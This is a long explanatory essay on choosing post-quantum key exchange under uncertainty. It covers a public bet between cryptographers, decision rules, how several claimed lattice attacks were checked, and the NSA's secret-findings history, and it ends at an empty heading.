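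A second bet, for $1,000, covers a weakening that falls short of a practical break. Green wins it if academic consensus or NIST puts ML-KEM-768 below 128 bits of security. Valsorda also owes Green a round of drinks if, by the deadline, people no longer consider ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, secure for new uses.

The bet's terms name arbiters and exclude software bugs and side channels, such as the timing differences behind KyberSlash. In *A bet on whether ML-KEM-768 or X25519 will break first*, a forum thread started by figsoda, one participant objected that bugs in the new code are the main reason many people want hybrids. Another replied that they would bet three times as much on post-quantum schemes alone if bugs counted, because ML-KEM is easier to implement safely and a hybrid has more parts that can go wrong. The bet can't settle that argument because it tests only the mathematics.

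We also can't learn much about how confident either man is from a bet with equal stakes. Someone who gives X25519 a 2% chance of being broken first and ML-KEM a 1% chance should take the same side as someone who gives them 60% and 5%. Valsorda joked that Green would not take his "correctly-leveraged bet", which presumably had unequal stakes.

A participant in the forum thread guessed that one scheme had a 15% chance of being broken and the other 30%, without saying which was which. Suppose X25519 is the weaker one, the two risks are independent, and each scheme is equally likely to be broken first if both are broken. The chance that neither is broken is 0.85 × 0.7, or about 60%. X25519 is broken first about 28% of the time and ML-KEM about 13%. On those figures, Valsorda could have staked almost $10,900 against Green's $5,000 and broken even on average.

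### The news of December 2026

The AI companies' undisclosed discoveries soon tested the wording of the bet. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded on December 2 that 256-bit elliptic curves, including X25519, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought ML-KEM was still secure. He inferred that the attack was classical, because a new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a machine to run it, and the agencies had not mentioned any progress toward building one.

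Three days later, Cook passed on a more specific rumour that an N-bit curve now offers N/3 bits of security instead of N/2. That would reduce a 256-bit curve from 128 bits of security to about 85, making an attack trillions of times easier. His rough estimates of the energy cost of such an attack range from $10 million to $1 billion.

Even if the rumour is true, Valsorda hasn't won, because the main wager requires a practical break and the smaller bet on a loss of security covers only ML-KEM-768. As Hall describes the terms, even a working classical attack on X25519 wouldn't count, because the break has to use Shor's algorithm. Valsorda may be right that X25519 is the weaker scheme and still not collect, because he expected a quantum attack to break it.

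### The case for stating odds

Treating confidence as a bet makes it harder to see any option as neutral. An organisation that keeps X25519 alone is betting that nobody will break it, with a quantum computer or a classical attack, while the data it protects still matters. One that moves to ML-KEM alone is betting that problems on structured lattices will stay hard to solve. Postponing the decision is also a bet, because traffic sent in the meantime relies on the old scheme.

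Stating odds also forces people to be specific. The cr.yp.to blog quotes a supporter of ML-KEM who wrote that he did not believe its risk "to be severe", and Valsorda has written that experts are "very confident" in lattices. A planner can't tell from either phrase whether the risk is one in ten or one in ten thousand. If the planner's break-even probability is 1%, those two risks lead to opposite decisions.

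An offer to bet would help to establish the number. Someone who puts the chance that ML-KEM-768 is broken by 2040 at 1% should be willing to risk $5,000 for any prize above about $51. Refusing wouldn't prove that they were bluffing, since few people want to tie up money for 14 years to win $51. But they would have to explain the refusal, and the explanation might reveal a doubt that "very confident" had concealed.

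### What a wager can't measure

A single bet is a poor test of anyone's judgement. Suppose one forecaster gives ML-KEM-768 a 5% chance of being broken by 2040 and another gives it 15%. If it survives, the first gave that outcome a 95% chance and the second 85%, so the result is only weak evidence that the first forecaster's judgement was better. Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts, so they can check whether it rains on about 15% of the days they give a 15% chance of rain, but forecasts about ML-KEM-768 surviving to 2040 can be checked against only one outcome.

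Forecasters also disagree about which past cases to compare a scheme with. By Bernstein's 2023 count, nearly half of the 2017 submissions had failed, but no attack had forced out any of the seven lattice candidates in the 2020 round by the end of 2022. Narrowing the comparison to schemes in public competitions doesn't solve the problem. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* found that failure rates differed significantly across three such processes, and not in the pattern one might expect. A forecaster can therefore defend a starting estimate anywhere from a few percent to nearly 50% by choosing a suitable comparison group.

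Green and Valsorda also agreed to their terms, and neither can lose more than a donation to charity. De Jong pointed out that the people who choose a scheme are often not the ones who would lose most if the choice is bad.

A secret break might never settle the bet. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA has known of an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves for more than a decade. His evidence includes the agency's 2015 list of approved algorithms, which left out the 256-bit curve P-256. That is weak evidence, because an agency protecting top-secret files might just want a larger security margin. But if Wang is right, X25519 was already broken when the two men made their bet. Without public proof, the bet could still end in 2040 with nobody paying, so a draw would not show that both schemes were unbroken.

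These objections are good reasons not to use the wager as a measure of risk. But the organisation still has to choose a scheme, so it still has to state odds. The objections are a reason to state them as a range and check whether the choice of scheme changes within it.

### Why the safer scheme may be the wrong one to use

The wager is only about which scheme is broken first, but a user also needs to know what an attacker could do afterwards. Whoever owned an early quantum computer would save it for valuable targets. A classical attack on ML-KEM that needed little computation could run on ordinary computers, and criminals could use it on any traffic they had recorded.

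Suppose again that X25519 has a 30% chance of falling while the data matters and ML-KEM has 15%. An attacker who can read a foreign ministry's traffic will do so 90% of the time, whatever it costs. For an online shop, the chance is only 1% if the attacker needs a quantum computer and 20% if a cheap classical attack is enough. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that someone reads the data:

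| Protection | Online shop | Foreign ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X25519 alone | 0.3% | 27% |
| ML-KEM alone | 3% | 13.5% |
| Both together | 0.045% | 4% |

In this example, ML-KEM is half as likely to be broken as the older cryptography, so Valsorda is more likely to win the bet. ML-KEM is also the better choice for the ministry. For the shop, it is ten times as risky as the older cryptography, because a break in ML-KEM would expose everyone, while the owner of a quantum computer would probably never attack a shop. The shop should prefer ML-KEM only if the chance of someone using a quantum computer against it is above 10%.

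Both do best with the hybrid, which lets them avoid choosing. The last row is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the two failures are independent. In October, Valsorda's *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers* (2026) recommended using X25519 and ML-KEM-768 together for key exchange, although he had bet that X25519 would fall first. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) gives the same advice, although the firm agrees with him that the common curves have probably weakened. If Cook's estimates are right, an attacker who had broken ML-KEM might still have to spend millions of dollars to break the X25519 half.

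### Choosing when the odds are in dispute

Decision theorists disagree about what to do when nobody can settle the probabilities. Suppose a ministry would lose 100 million if someone read an archive it is about to send. Keeping X25519 costs nothing extra, moving to ML-KEM costs 2 million, and using both costs 2.1 million. The ministry's advisers put the chance of X25519 falling in time anywhere from 10% to 90%, and the chance of ML-KEM falling from 1% to 15%. They can't agree whether the two risks are independent or overlap as much as those percentages allow. The table gives the cost plus the expected loss, in millions:

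| Option | Expected total, best to worst estimates | Total if every scheme falls | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep X25519 | 10 to 90 | 100 | 87 |
| ML-KEM alone | 3 to 17 | 102 | 13.4 |
| Both | 2.2 to 17.1 | 102.1 | 2.1 |

An expected-value rule requires the ministry to settle on one set of probabilities. If X25519 has a 30% chance of being broken and ML-KEM has an independent 15% chance, the totals are 30 for X25519, 17 for ML-KEM and 6.6 for the hybrid of both, so the hybrid is easily the best choice. The rule uses all the information in those estimates, but it treats a number that the advisers have barely agreed on the same as one measured from thousands of cases.

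A strict worst-case rule ignores probabilities and compares options only by their worst outcome. Here, the worst outcome is that attackers break every scheme and the ministry has wasted whatever it spent on protection. Doing nothing is best under this rule because it is the cheapest option. De Jong got the opposite answer from a similar rule because she left this outcome out.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a milder version in 1989. The decision-maker works out each option's expected result under every probability estimate they take seriously, then picks the option whose worst expected result is best. This rule favours ML-KEM alone, at 17 million against 17.1 million for the hybrid. The difference of 0.1 million is the extra cost of keeping X25519, which is wasted if X25519 is always broken whenever ML-KEM is. Few cryptographers believe that, but under this rule a single extreme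 assumption can determine the choice.

Leonard Savage's regret rule, from 1951, compares each option with the best one available under the same estimates. If ML-KEM's risk is 15%, X25519's is 10% and the two are independent, ML-KEM alone would cost 17 million and the hybrid of both 3.6 million, so choosing ML-KEM alone has a regret of 13.4 million. The hybrid's regret can never exceed the 2.1 million spent on it, because an attacker has to break both algorithms, so the hybrid is the best choice under this rule.

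In robust choice, the ministry looks for an option that does tolerably well under every estimate its advisers can defend, rather than the best option. It then asks what would make that option fail. The hybrid is never more than 2.1 million worse than the best choice, and it fails badly only if something breaks both halves. The ministry can reduce that danger, for example by adding a scheme from another mathematical family. This suits the migration better than a fixed worst-case rule, because experts can debate specific ways of failing even when they can't agree on a probability.

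The method depends on having an option that is both easy to adopt and different from the others, which key exchange has. But if double signatures would delay the whole migration by a year, no choice does well under every estimate, and the ministry still has to decide which risks it considers more likely.

### Migrating without a quantum computer

In 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits argued that the migration would be worthwhile even if nobody ever built a code-breaking quantum computer, because a mathematical advance might break the old systems. If the December reports are right, that warning has come true, at least for elliptic curves.

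People who switched early because they feared quantum computers may already have benefited. Latacora cites a Cloudflare figure that 73% of human traffic to Cloudflare's network now uses post-quantum encryption. If a classical attack breaks X25519, ML-KEM still protects those connections. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, suggesting that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards.

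The case for ML-KEM is also simpler if one assumes that no large quantum computer will ever exist. Anthropic's November quantum attack on structured lattices would then be harmless, and the company reported no better classical attack.

The evidence does not support every part of Trail of Bits' argument, however. The firm worried mainly about a single discovery that would break nearly all the old systems. Prince told people to assume that the new findings affect RSA as well as elliptic curves, but Cook has heard that nothing has changed for RSA, and Valsorda notes that the NSA's list of algorithms to look for doesn't include it. If Cook and Valsorda are right, RSA and elliptic curves are less alike in practice than the argument suggests.

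Moving to a larger elliptic curve could also counter a classical attack of the kind in the rumour. If an N-bit curve offered only N/3 bits of security, the 384-bit curve P-384 would still offer 128, as much as people thought they were getting from 256-bit curves. Its signatures take 96 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. Someone certain that quantum computers would never arrive could reasonably switch to P-384 and wait for smaller post-quantum signatures. Valsorda accepts P-384 only as a stopgap, because quantum computers are still coming and attacks on elliptic curves may improve.

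The benefit also depends on who might attack. If breaking one key costs $10 million or more, a ministry has reason to hurry, but nobody will spend that much to read an ordinary shop's orders. This hardly matters for key exchange, because the hybrid adds so little overhead that even a small chance of a cheaper attack justifies it. For signatures, the shop's main reason to adopt ML-DSA is still the chance that someone builds a quantum computer that can break the old keys.

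## Checking a claimed attack on the new schemes

An organisation that has estimated the odds of ML-KEM being broken has to decide how to revise them when someone announces an attack, usually before experts have checked it. Between April 2024 and November 2026, researchers announced four major quantum attacks on the lattice problems behind the new standards. Experts found fatal flaws in three within about two weeks. The fourth, from Anthropic, is a real advance, but it doesn't threaten any key in use.

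### What to ask about a claim

The first thing to check is which problem the attack solves. "Breaking" a scheme can mean recovering the key, reading a message, or telling a public key from random data, which may do no harm. An attack may also solve a mathematical problem that is only related to the one protecting the keys. Someone then has to show that the connection between the two problems holds at the sizes in use.

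In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on a shortened version of AES-128. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that the attack covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling and requires the attacker to choose 2^105 messages and have them all encrypted under the victim's key. Nobody uses the seven-round version, so people who rely on AES didn't need to do anything.

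A reader should also check whether the attack needs a quantum computer or could be run immediately on a classical one. If it needs a quantum computer, nobody can use it yet, although it may eventually expose traffic that someone is recording today.

Many good attacks are heuristic, meaning that they include steps that seem to work but that nobody has proved, so a missing proof is no reason to dismiss a claim. Where there is a proof, it may be written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That check settles whether the stated theorem is true, but people still have to check that the theorem matches the headline claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, recommends some tests for Lean code that an AI wrote. As an example of what the checking is worth, it cites the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI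 released in October 2026. About 45% of them came with Lean code, and a sign error has since led to the retraction of three that had none.

Another question is whether anyone has tried the attack on a small key. Anthropic did this for HAWK by recovering two keys for a reduced version. A quantum attack is harder to try, but ordinary computers can often carry out its steps at very small sizes. The answers to these questions help answer the one most people care about, which is whether the attack would be practical against a deployed scheme with the keys people use.

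### Chen's step nine

On April 10, 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) presented a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors. Through Regev's reduction, the algorithm would also have found approximately shortest vectors in every n-dimensional lattice, to within a factor of about n^4.5. No previously known quantum algorithm could do this in less than exponential time for any factor polynomial in n.

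Even if Chen's attack had been correct, it would not have broken ML-KEM. Learning with errors gets easier as the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around to zero, gets larger relative to the errors. For errors of a fixed small size, Chen's method needed a modulus of roughly n², where n is the dimension. For n = 768 that is about 590,000, while ML-KEM-768 uses a modulus of 3,329. Chen acknowledged this, but cryptographers worried that someone would soon extend the attack to smaller moduli.

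Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, raised two doubts on April 15 that apply to most such papers. Nobody had reviewed this one, and nobody could run a quantum algorithm of that size to check whether it was as fast as its author believed. He also wasn't surprised by the claim, because he thought lattice systems had received too little analysis for anyone to be confident in them.

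Three days later Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the ninth step of the algorithm. Chen didn't know how to fix it and withdrew the main claim the same day, eight days after posting it. He left the rest of the paper online, hoping its techniques would be useful elsewhere.

### An attack that ignored the secret

Ming-Xing Luo, of Southwest Jiaotong University in Chengdu, posted four preprints between April 17 and May 17, 2026. The last, *Module Lattice Security (Part IV)* (Luo, 2026), presented a quantum attack on ML-KEM with a success rate of at least 99%. Luo also claimed to break Falcon, HAWK and the NTRU schemes, all with about 1,400 logical qubits and 100 million gates. Google's team thinks a quantum computer of roughly that size could break an elliptic-curve key, so if Luo had been right, the migration would have added almost no protection against quantum computers.

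Ivezic (2026), in *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU*, worked through the series with the cryptographer Jasmine Sandler and found a flaw. Luo writes the public key as a square table of numbers and attacks the table's determinant, which doesn't depend on the secret. For example, suppose a two-by-two table has 17 and 0 in the top row and t and 1 in the bottom row, where t is the only entry that the secret affects. The determinant is 17 × 1 − 0 × t, which is 17 whatever t is. Two people with the same public coefficients and different secrets would give the attacker the same number, so the attacker couldn't use it to tell their secrets apart.

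The series had other problems. Luo's own formula for precision implies that the largest stage needs 64 registers of 46,080 qubits each, or about 2.9 million qubits instead of 1,400. The claim about NTRU relied on a Part V that Luo hadn't posted. Luo's 100,000 simulated trials tested a statistical model of the errors, not the attack itself. An ordinary computer could have carried out every step at the smallest sizes, and a single attempt to recover a toy key would have exposed the problem.

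By May 25, eight days after Part IV appeared, two experts had confirmed that the attack fails. Daniel Apon, the former NIST cryptographer, agreed that the determinant is independent of the secret. Thomas Espitau, who co-wrote a paper on HAWK that Luo cited, pointed out that the attack returns a single number from the underlying number system when it should return a short list of them. He also said that the result Luo attributed to that paper isn't in it.

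### Simon and the dihedral coset problem

Daniel Simon's claim was much harder to ignore, because his 1994 quantum algorithm led directly to Shor's and he now works on cryptography at Amazon Web Services. In a new draft, he claimed to solve the dihedral coset problem in polynomial time. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) reports that the draft was dated July 31, 2026, and went online on August 6.

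The problem is to find a hidden distance, s, on a clock with N hours. Each sample is a quantum superposition of two positions on the clock, a random one and the one s hours later. Measuring a sample gives one of the two positions at random and destroys the other, so it reveals nothing about s. An algorithm has to combine many samples before it measures the answer. A quantum Fourier transform first turns each sample into a known random number, called its label, and a single qubit that depends on both the label and s. The algorithm then has to combine qubits whose labels add up to a useful total, without leaving any trace of which ones it combined. Regev showed that a fast way to solve a certain number puzzle in superposition would make this possible, but nobody has one. Simon proposed to erase the trace by grouping the samples and applying a much simpler transform.

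Regev had also shown that a solution would break lattice problems. The best known method, which Greg Kuperberg found in 2005, takes about 2^√(log N) steps. Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025) show in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* that converting learning with errors in n dimensions produces a clock with about 2^(n²) hours. Log N is then about n², so Kuperberg's method takes at least about 2^n steps and does no better than an ordinary computer. A polynomial-time method would be fast even on a clock that large.

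Simon's claim most directly concerned unstructured lattices, so it threatened FrodoKEM, the usual choice of people who distrust structure, more directly than ML-KEM, as Ivezic noted in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (Ivezic, 2026). Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng had just connected ML-KEM's structured problem to a variant of the dihedral problem, but nobody had worked out whether the connection holds for ML-KEM's own modulus and errors. The algorithm would also have been slow, because the number of samples it needed grows at least as fast as n^13. Doubling n would have required at least 8,192 times as many samples.

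Apon, Bernstein and several others checked the draft in a public chat group, with Simon taking part. They soon found gaps in two of its lemmas. In one, Simon had replaced a sum of positive and negative terms, which might cancel, with a quantity that can't be negative. The sign determines the bit that the algorithm reports, so with the wrong sign it would give the wrong answer every time, and running it again would only make that answer look more certain. On August 10 Apon said he believed the other lemma was false. Simon defended it in a revised draft the next day, and Apon replied that night with a one-page counterexample.

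The algorithm could still work even though its proof is faulty, and someone might find a better proof. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had made that unlikely by August 15. They proved that after its third step the algorithm uses only about the top third of each label. Any method of the same kind that uses so little can beat a coin toss at guessing the last bit of s by at most about 2^(−n/3) times a polynomial. Ignoring the polynomial, that is one part in 2^100 when n is 300. The algorithm must be wrong unless it takes at least about 2^(n/9) steps. The three also published Lean code so that anyone could check the argument. Simon's draft had relied on a personal communication from Ragavan for one of its conclusions.

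Security Cryptography Whatever, the podcast on which Peikert discussed the summer's results, said the claim "made everyone freak out for about a week", and the public uncertainty lasted nine days. Simon added a note about the no-go proof on October 7 and posted a revised paper the next day, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn their result. They know of no way around it but don't claim that none exists. Their theorem covers Simon's algorithm and methods that discard information in the same way, so another approach to the dihedral coset problem could still succeed.

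Bai and colleagues made real progress on a variant of the problem in 2025, but their algorithm needs more samples than the conversion from learning with errors provides. It also works only when the modulus is a power of two, and ML-KEM's modulus, 3,329, is not. They said their result does not weaken learning with errors at the usual settings.

### The disputed attack on McEliece

On August 10, while people were still arguing about Simon's lemmas, Ghoshal, Ishai, Jain and Sun published a paper on Classic McEliece. Its techniques need no quantum computer, which makes the paper potentially more urgent than any of the lattice claims. The method for telling a public key from random data is harmless by itself and runs in quasi-polynomial time, only a little slower than polynomial.

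The dispute is over the extension that decrypts messages, which the security company Keyfactor calls heuristic. The dispute has lasted longer than any of the false alarms because nobody has shown whether the extension works.

If decryption took about 2^115 operations, the figure Peikert remembered for distinguishing, it would still be far beyond what anyone can perform. But it would be about 270 million times less work than NIST's benchmark of 2^143, so the designers would need larger keys for a scheme that people already avoid because of its key size. The attack is classical, so researchers can test its doubtful steps on small codes. Repeated success on codes of increasing size would be good evidence that those steps work, even without a proof.

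### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed drafts of four papers to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16, 2026, and published the papers on November 30. Unreleased Claude models produced the research. One paper describes an attack on structured lattices, with a machine-checked proof, and the other three strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

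News of the attack got out before the papers did. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono had AI models guess titles until one matched the hash. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, took the result to be correct and concluded from the title that the problems behind the NIST standards could "no longer be considered quantumly hard". He saw no imminent danger, since the attack needed a quantum computer and had enormous constants. Once he had seen the paper, he added the qualification that the attack slows down drastically as the number of blocks in the lattice grows, and that its effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

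The formula makes this clearer. For a structured lattice with k blocks of n numbers each (mathematicians call k the rank), the attack takes about

n^(poly(k) · log n)

steps, where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k. In a polynomial-time algorithm the exponent would be a fixed number. Here it contains log n, which grows, but very slowly. Such running times are called quasi-polynomial.

Suppose k stays fixed while n doubles from 256 to 512. Since n is 2^(log n) with logarithms to base 2, the number of steps is 2 raised to an exponent proportional to (log n)². As n doubles, (log n)² rises from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by about 27%. With the older attacks, doubling n roughly doubles the exponent. Longer blocks therefore add much less security against a quantum attacker than cryptographers had believed.

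ML-KEM keeps n at 256, however, and its three versions use two, three and four blocks, which makes poly(k) larger. To see how much this matters, suppose that poly(k) is k³ and that every hidden constant is one. The true values are different, but the pattern is similar. A lattice with 1,024 dimensions can then be very easy or very hard to attack, depending on how the designer divides it up:

| Number of blocks, k | Numbers per block, n | Illustrative steps |
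| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,024 | 2^100 |
| 2 | 512 | 2^648 |
| 4 (as in ML-KEM-1024) | 256 | 2^4,096 |

CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, even after using AI models to optimise it and making assumptions that favoured the attacker. A quantum computer that had performed a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 2^118. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) gives the running time as longer than the life of the galaxy.

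CIRG's estimate covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so Falcon needs its own check. Falcon uses few blocks, with 512 or 1,024 numbers in each, and gets stronger by lengthening them, which is the change that helps least against this attack. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) includes Falcon among the schemes whose strength researchers should reassess. Nothing suggests that anyone could carry out the attack on Falcon, but NIST hasn't finished the Falcon standard and can still wait for an estimate before finishing it.

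### What the reviewers and NIST advised

CIRG, which has 21 members from universities and industry, advised everyone to continue the migration and to choose the highest security level each application can support. This fits the formula, because moving from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 doubles the number of blocks and so adds protection against the new attack as well as the old ones. The panel strongly urged NIST and similar bodies to standardise more schemes of different designs, even if they are less efficient.

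On December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It told organisations to speed up their migration aggressively, starting with critical and high-risk systems. It also called for an urgent review of existing projections, because AI is making better tools for analysing cryptography.

Ryan, of Trail of Bits, gave more cautious advice two days before NIST's statement. He said people already using ML-KEM or ML-DSA should do nothing for now, because a mistake made while hurriedly changing keys or algorithms would be more dangerous than the attack. He expected experts to need weeks or months to work out the consequences. His advice is compatible with NIST's because it concerns people who have already moved to the new schemes.

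The main disagreement is about where the attack might lead. Anthropic reported slightly less long-term confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though it still ranked them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. It had tested its method and concluded that nobody could turn it into a practical threat. CIRG expects improvements soon and doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. Aaronson also warns that people often improve bad constants.

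CIRG's position is easier to defend. Anthropic's conclusion reflects its own failed attempts, and outsiders had studied the papers for only two weeks when it published. The attack still needs more than 2^1,000 operations, so it would have to become at least 2^857 times faster to need fewer than 2^143. But that means shrinking the exponent by a factor of seven, and exponents in a first paper can be much larger than necessary. In August, people using AI models took only days to raise the exponent in OpenAI's closest vector result from 1/400 to almost 1/2. None of the assessments published by December 5 mentions an improved attack.

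### How far belief should move

A claim should change someone's estimate only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the scheme is weak than if it is sound. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that somebody will find a feasible quantum attack on structured lattices while the data still matters. If Anthropic's theorem is three times as likely to appear if such an attack exists than if none does, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If it is only one and a half times as likely, the chance rises to about 14%.

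Planners can't calculate the right multiplier, but they can give reasons for their estimate. The theorem shows that structure helps a quantum attacker much more than most people thought, and it gives researchers a new method to improve. Both suggest a multiplier well above one. But the method gets its speed from long blocks, which ML-KEM doesn't have, and at real key sizes it is far worse than known attacks. A planner who jumped from 10% to 90% would have to explain why the speedup should carry over to short blocks.

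The same theorem shouldn't change beliefs about classical attacks much, because it has no classical version. The estimated chance of a better attack on unstructured lattices should go down slightly, because Anthropic searched for one and found none, and three of its papers give theoretical reasons for trusting these lattices.

A refuted claim is little evidence that a scheme is weak, because people post flawed attacks on sound schemes as well as weak ones. After Luo's error came to light, the planner should therefore have gone back to the original 10%. Simon's failure is perhaps mildly reassuring, because an expert made a serious attempt and others who studied it closely found no way to make it work.

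Deciding what to do is harder in the week or two before anyone knows whether a claimed attack works. Suppose the planner gives a newly posted claim a 10% chance of being right, and would put the danger at 50% if it is right and 10% if it is wrong. Until the claim is settled, the planner should put the danger at 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10%, or 14%. That rise from 10% is too small to justify halting a migration. Organisations that stopped would keep sending data under X25519 alone, and in all three false alarms they would have restarted within about two weeks.

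The planner trying to improve on a flat 10% would have learned more from what the claimants said about deployed schemes than from who they were. Chen and Simon presented no attack on ML-KEM at the sizes in use, and Anthropic stated that its attack was impractical at those sizes. Only Luo claimed a full break, and that paper contained the most elementary error. Ivezic did consider reputation. He noted that Luo had never published on lattices, and he took Simon seriously partly because of his record. Reputation is a sensible guide to which paper to read first, but Luo's claim and Simon's both failed in a little over a week.

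### Why everyone advised carrying on

It makes sense to respond to an attack on the new schemes by adopting them faster, because a quantum computer would break the old ones with much less effort. Google estimates that breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^26 Toffoli gates, while the new attack takes more than 2^1,000 operations. Any machine that could decrypt ML-KEM traffic with Anthropic's method could therefore decrypt X25519 traffic almost at once.

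This argument is sound, but it covers only attackers who have a quantum computer. A company deciding whether to replace X25519 with ML-KEM needs to know which is more likely to be broken by a criminal with ordinary processors, and that can't be determined by comparing quantum gate counts. A scheme could resist every quantum computer built in the next 20 years, because none is large enough, and still have a weakness that an ordinary computer can exploit. SIKE was designed to resist quantum computers, but researchers broke it using a single core of an ordinary processor.

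Against a classical attacker, the case for moving has to rest on other evidence. Anthropic searched for a better classical attack and found none, and the classical attacks built on the October refutation are far from practical. In the first week of December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that their undisclosed findings, which concern cryptography now protecting the internet, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. This evidence favours moving, but it consists only of recent searches and company statements, whereas the quantum comparison rests on a factor of more than 2^970.

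A company that adds ML-KEM and keeps X25519 doesn't have to rely on this weaker evidence, so the advice to continue with hybrid key exchange is right for nearly everyone. The security of using ML-KEM alone, or signing with ML-DSA alone, also depends on structured lattices withstanding attacks by ordinary computers.

The advice also leaves open which new scheme to adopt. Quantum computers are a reason to stop relying on X25519 alone, but FrodoKEM would address that just as well as ML-KEM. Aaronson remembers asking, when NIST chose structured lattices in 2022, why anyone would "dance on the ledge" to save on key size, and he never got a fully satisfying answer. Saving data is a fair reason for a web page whose contents will soon be worthless, but a much less convincing one for an archive that must stay secret for 40 years. If by then someone has improved Anthropic's attack enough and has a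 machine to run it on, they could read whatever was recorded under X25519 and ML-KEM, so the archive's owner has good reason to add FrodoKEM now.

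## Acting on findings that are kept secret

Experts could refute the claims of Chen, Luo and Simon within days because all three had published their methods. Sometimes, though, a government or company announces that cryptography is weaker than people think and keeps the evidence to itself. Outsiders can't check the mathematics, so they have to judge how credible the announcer is and decide how much to do in response.

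### The NSA's announcement of 2015

In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would move to quantum-resistant algorithms "in the not too distant future". For ten years it had urged the US government's suppliers to adopt elliptic curves. It now told those that hadn't done so not to spend much on switching and to prepare for the new algorithms instead. No post-quantum standards existed, and no public breakthrough in quantum computing explained the timing.

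The agency also dropped the weaker of its two sets of approved algorithms. That set, which it had allowed for secret but not top-secret information, included AES-128 and the 256-bit curve P-256. The agency kept the 384-bit curve P-384 and accepted RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits for the time being.

In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), Neal Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes examined theories about why the NSA announced that year that it would move to post-quantum cryptography. Some people suspected that the agency had secretly broken elliptic curves or was close to having a quantum computer. Others thought it could break RSA or the post-quantum candidates and wanted more people to use them. Other theories were that the agency was thinking only of government users, hoped Russia and China would waste money copying it, or wanted to distance itself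 from elliptic curves after a scandal. Koblitz and Menezes could not prove any of these theories.

Most of the theories conflict with something the NSA did. If it had broken elliptic curves in general, it would probably not have kept P-384 for top-secret files. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and reported by the Washington Post in 2014 described an NSA quantum computing programme with a budget of about $80 million and showed no sign that it was ahead of university laboratories. And if the NSA was steering people towards systems it could break, its own government's suppliers would have adopted those systems too.

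The simplest explanation for the NSA's announcement is Mosca's inequality. The NSA protects information that must stay secret for decades (x), on equipment that takes many years to replace (y), so x + y was already large. It could have made the announcement without any secret discovery.

Acting on the NSA's announcement was sensible whichever theory was right, and NIST opened its competition the following year. But the NSA gave no date for the transition, and the first standards came nine years after the announcement, so a supplier that had put off adopting elliptic curves in order to switch only once had a long wait.

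### Why people doubted the agency

The scandal concerned Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted and NIST had standardised in 2006. Encryption keys are made from the output of such generators, so anyone who can predict that output can work out the keys.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It computes sQ and outputs most of the result, then computes sP to get its next secret number. If whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, they can multiply sQ by d to get sP, and so learn the next secret number and everything that follows. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, but a computer can try all 65,536 possibilities in very little time.

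Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They didn't accuse anyone of knowing d, and nobody has publicly proved that the NSA does. But in 2013, newspapers reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. NIST dropped Dual_EC_DRBG in 2014.

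An older case counts in the agency's favour. In the 1970s the NSA helped IBM with the cipher DES, and critics suspected that the cipher's unexplained tables of numbers hid a weakness. Around 1990, academics discovered a powerful attack method and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed in 1994 that his team had known the method 20 years earlier and had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. But DES had a 56-bit key, which many people thought too short even at the time.

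The NSA both protects American secrets and reads foreign ones, so its advice may serve either purpose. It helps to check whether following the advice means trusting something that only the agency could exploit. Dual_EC_DRBG failed this check because its users had to trust whoever chose the constants P and Q. ML-KEM has no equivalent, because it generates each key's public coefficients by hashing a fresh random value. The NSA might still know an attack on structured lattices, but other people could find it too, and a hybrid offers some protection.

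### Google's proof without the circuit

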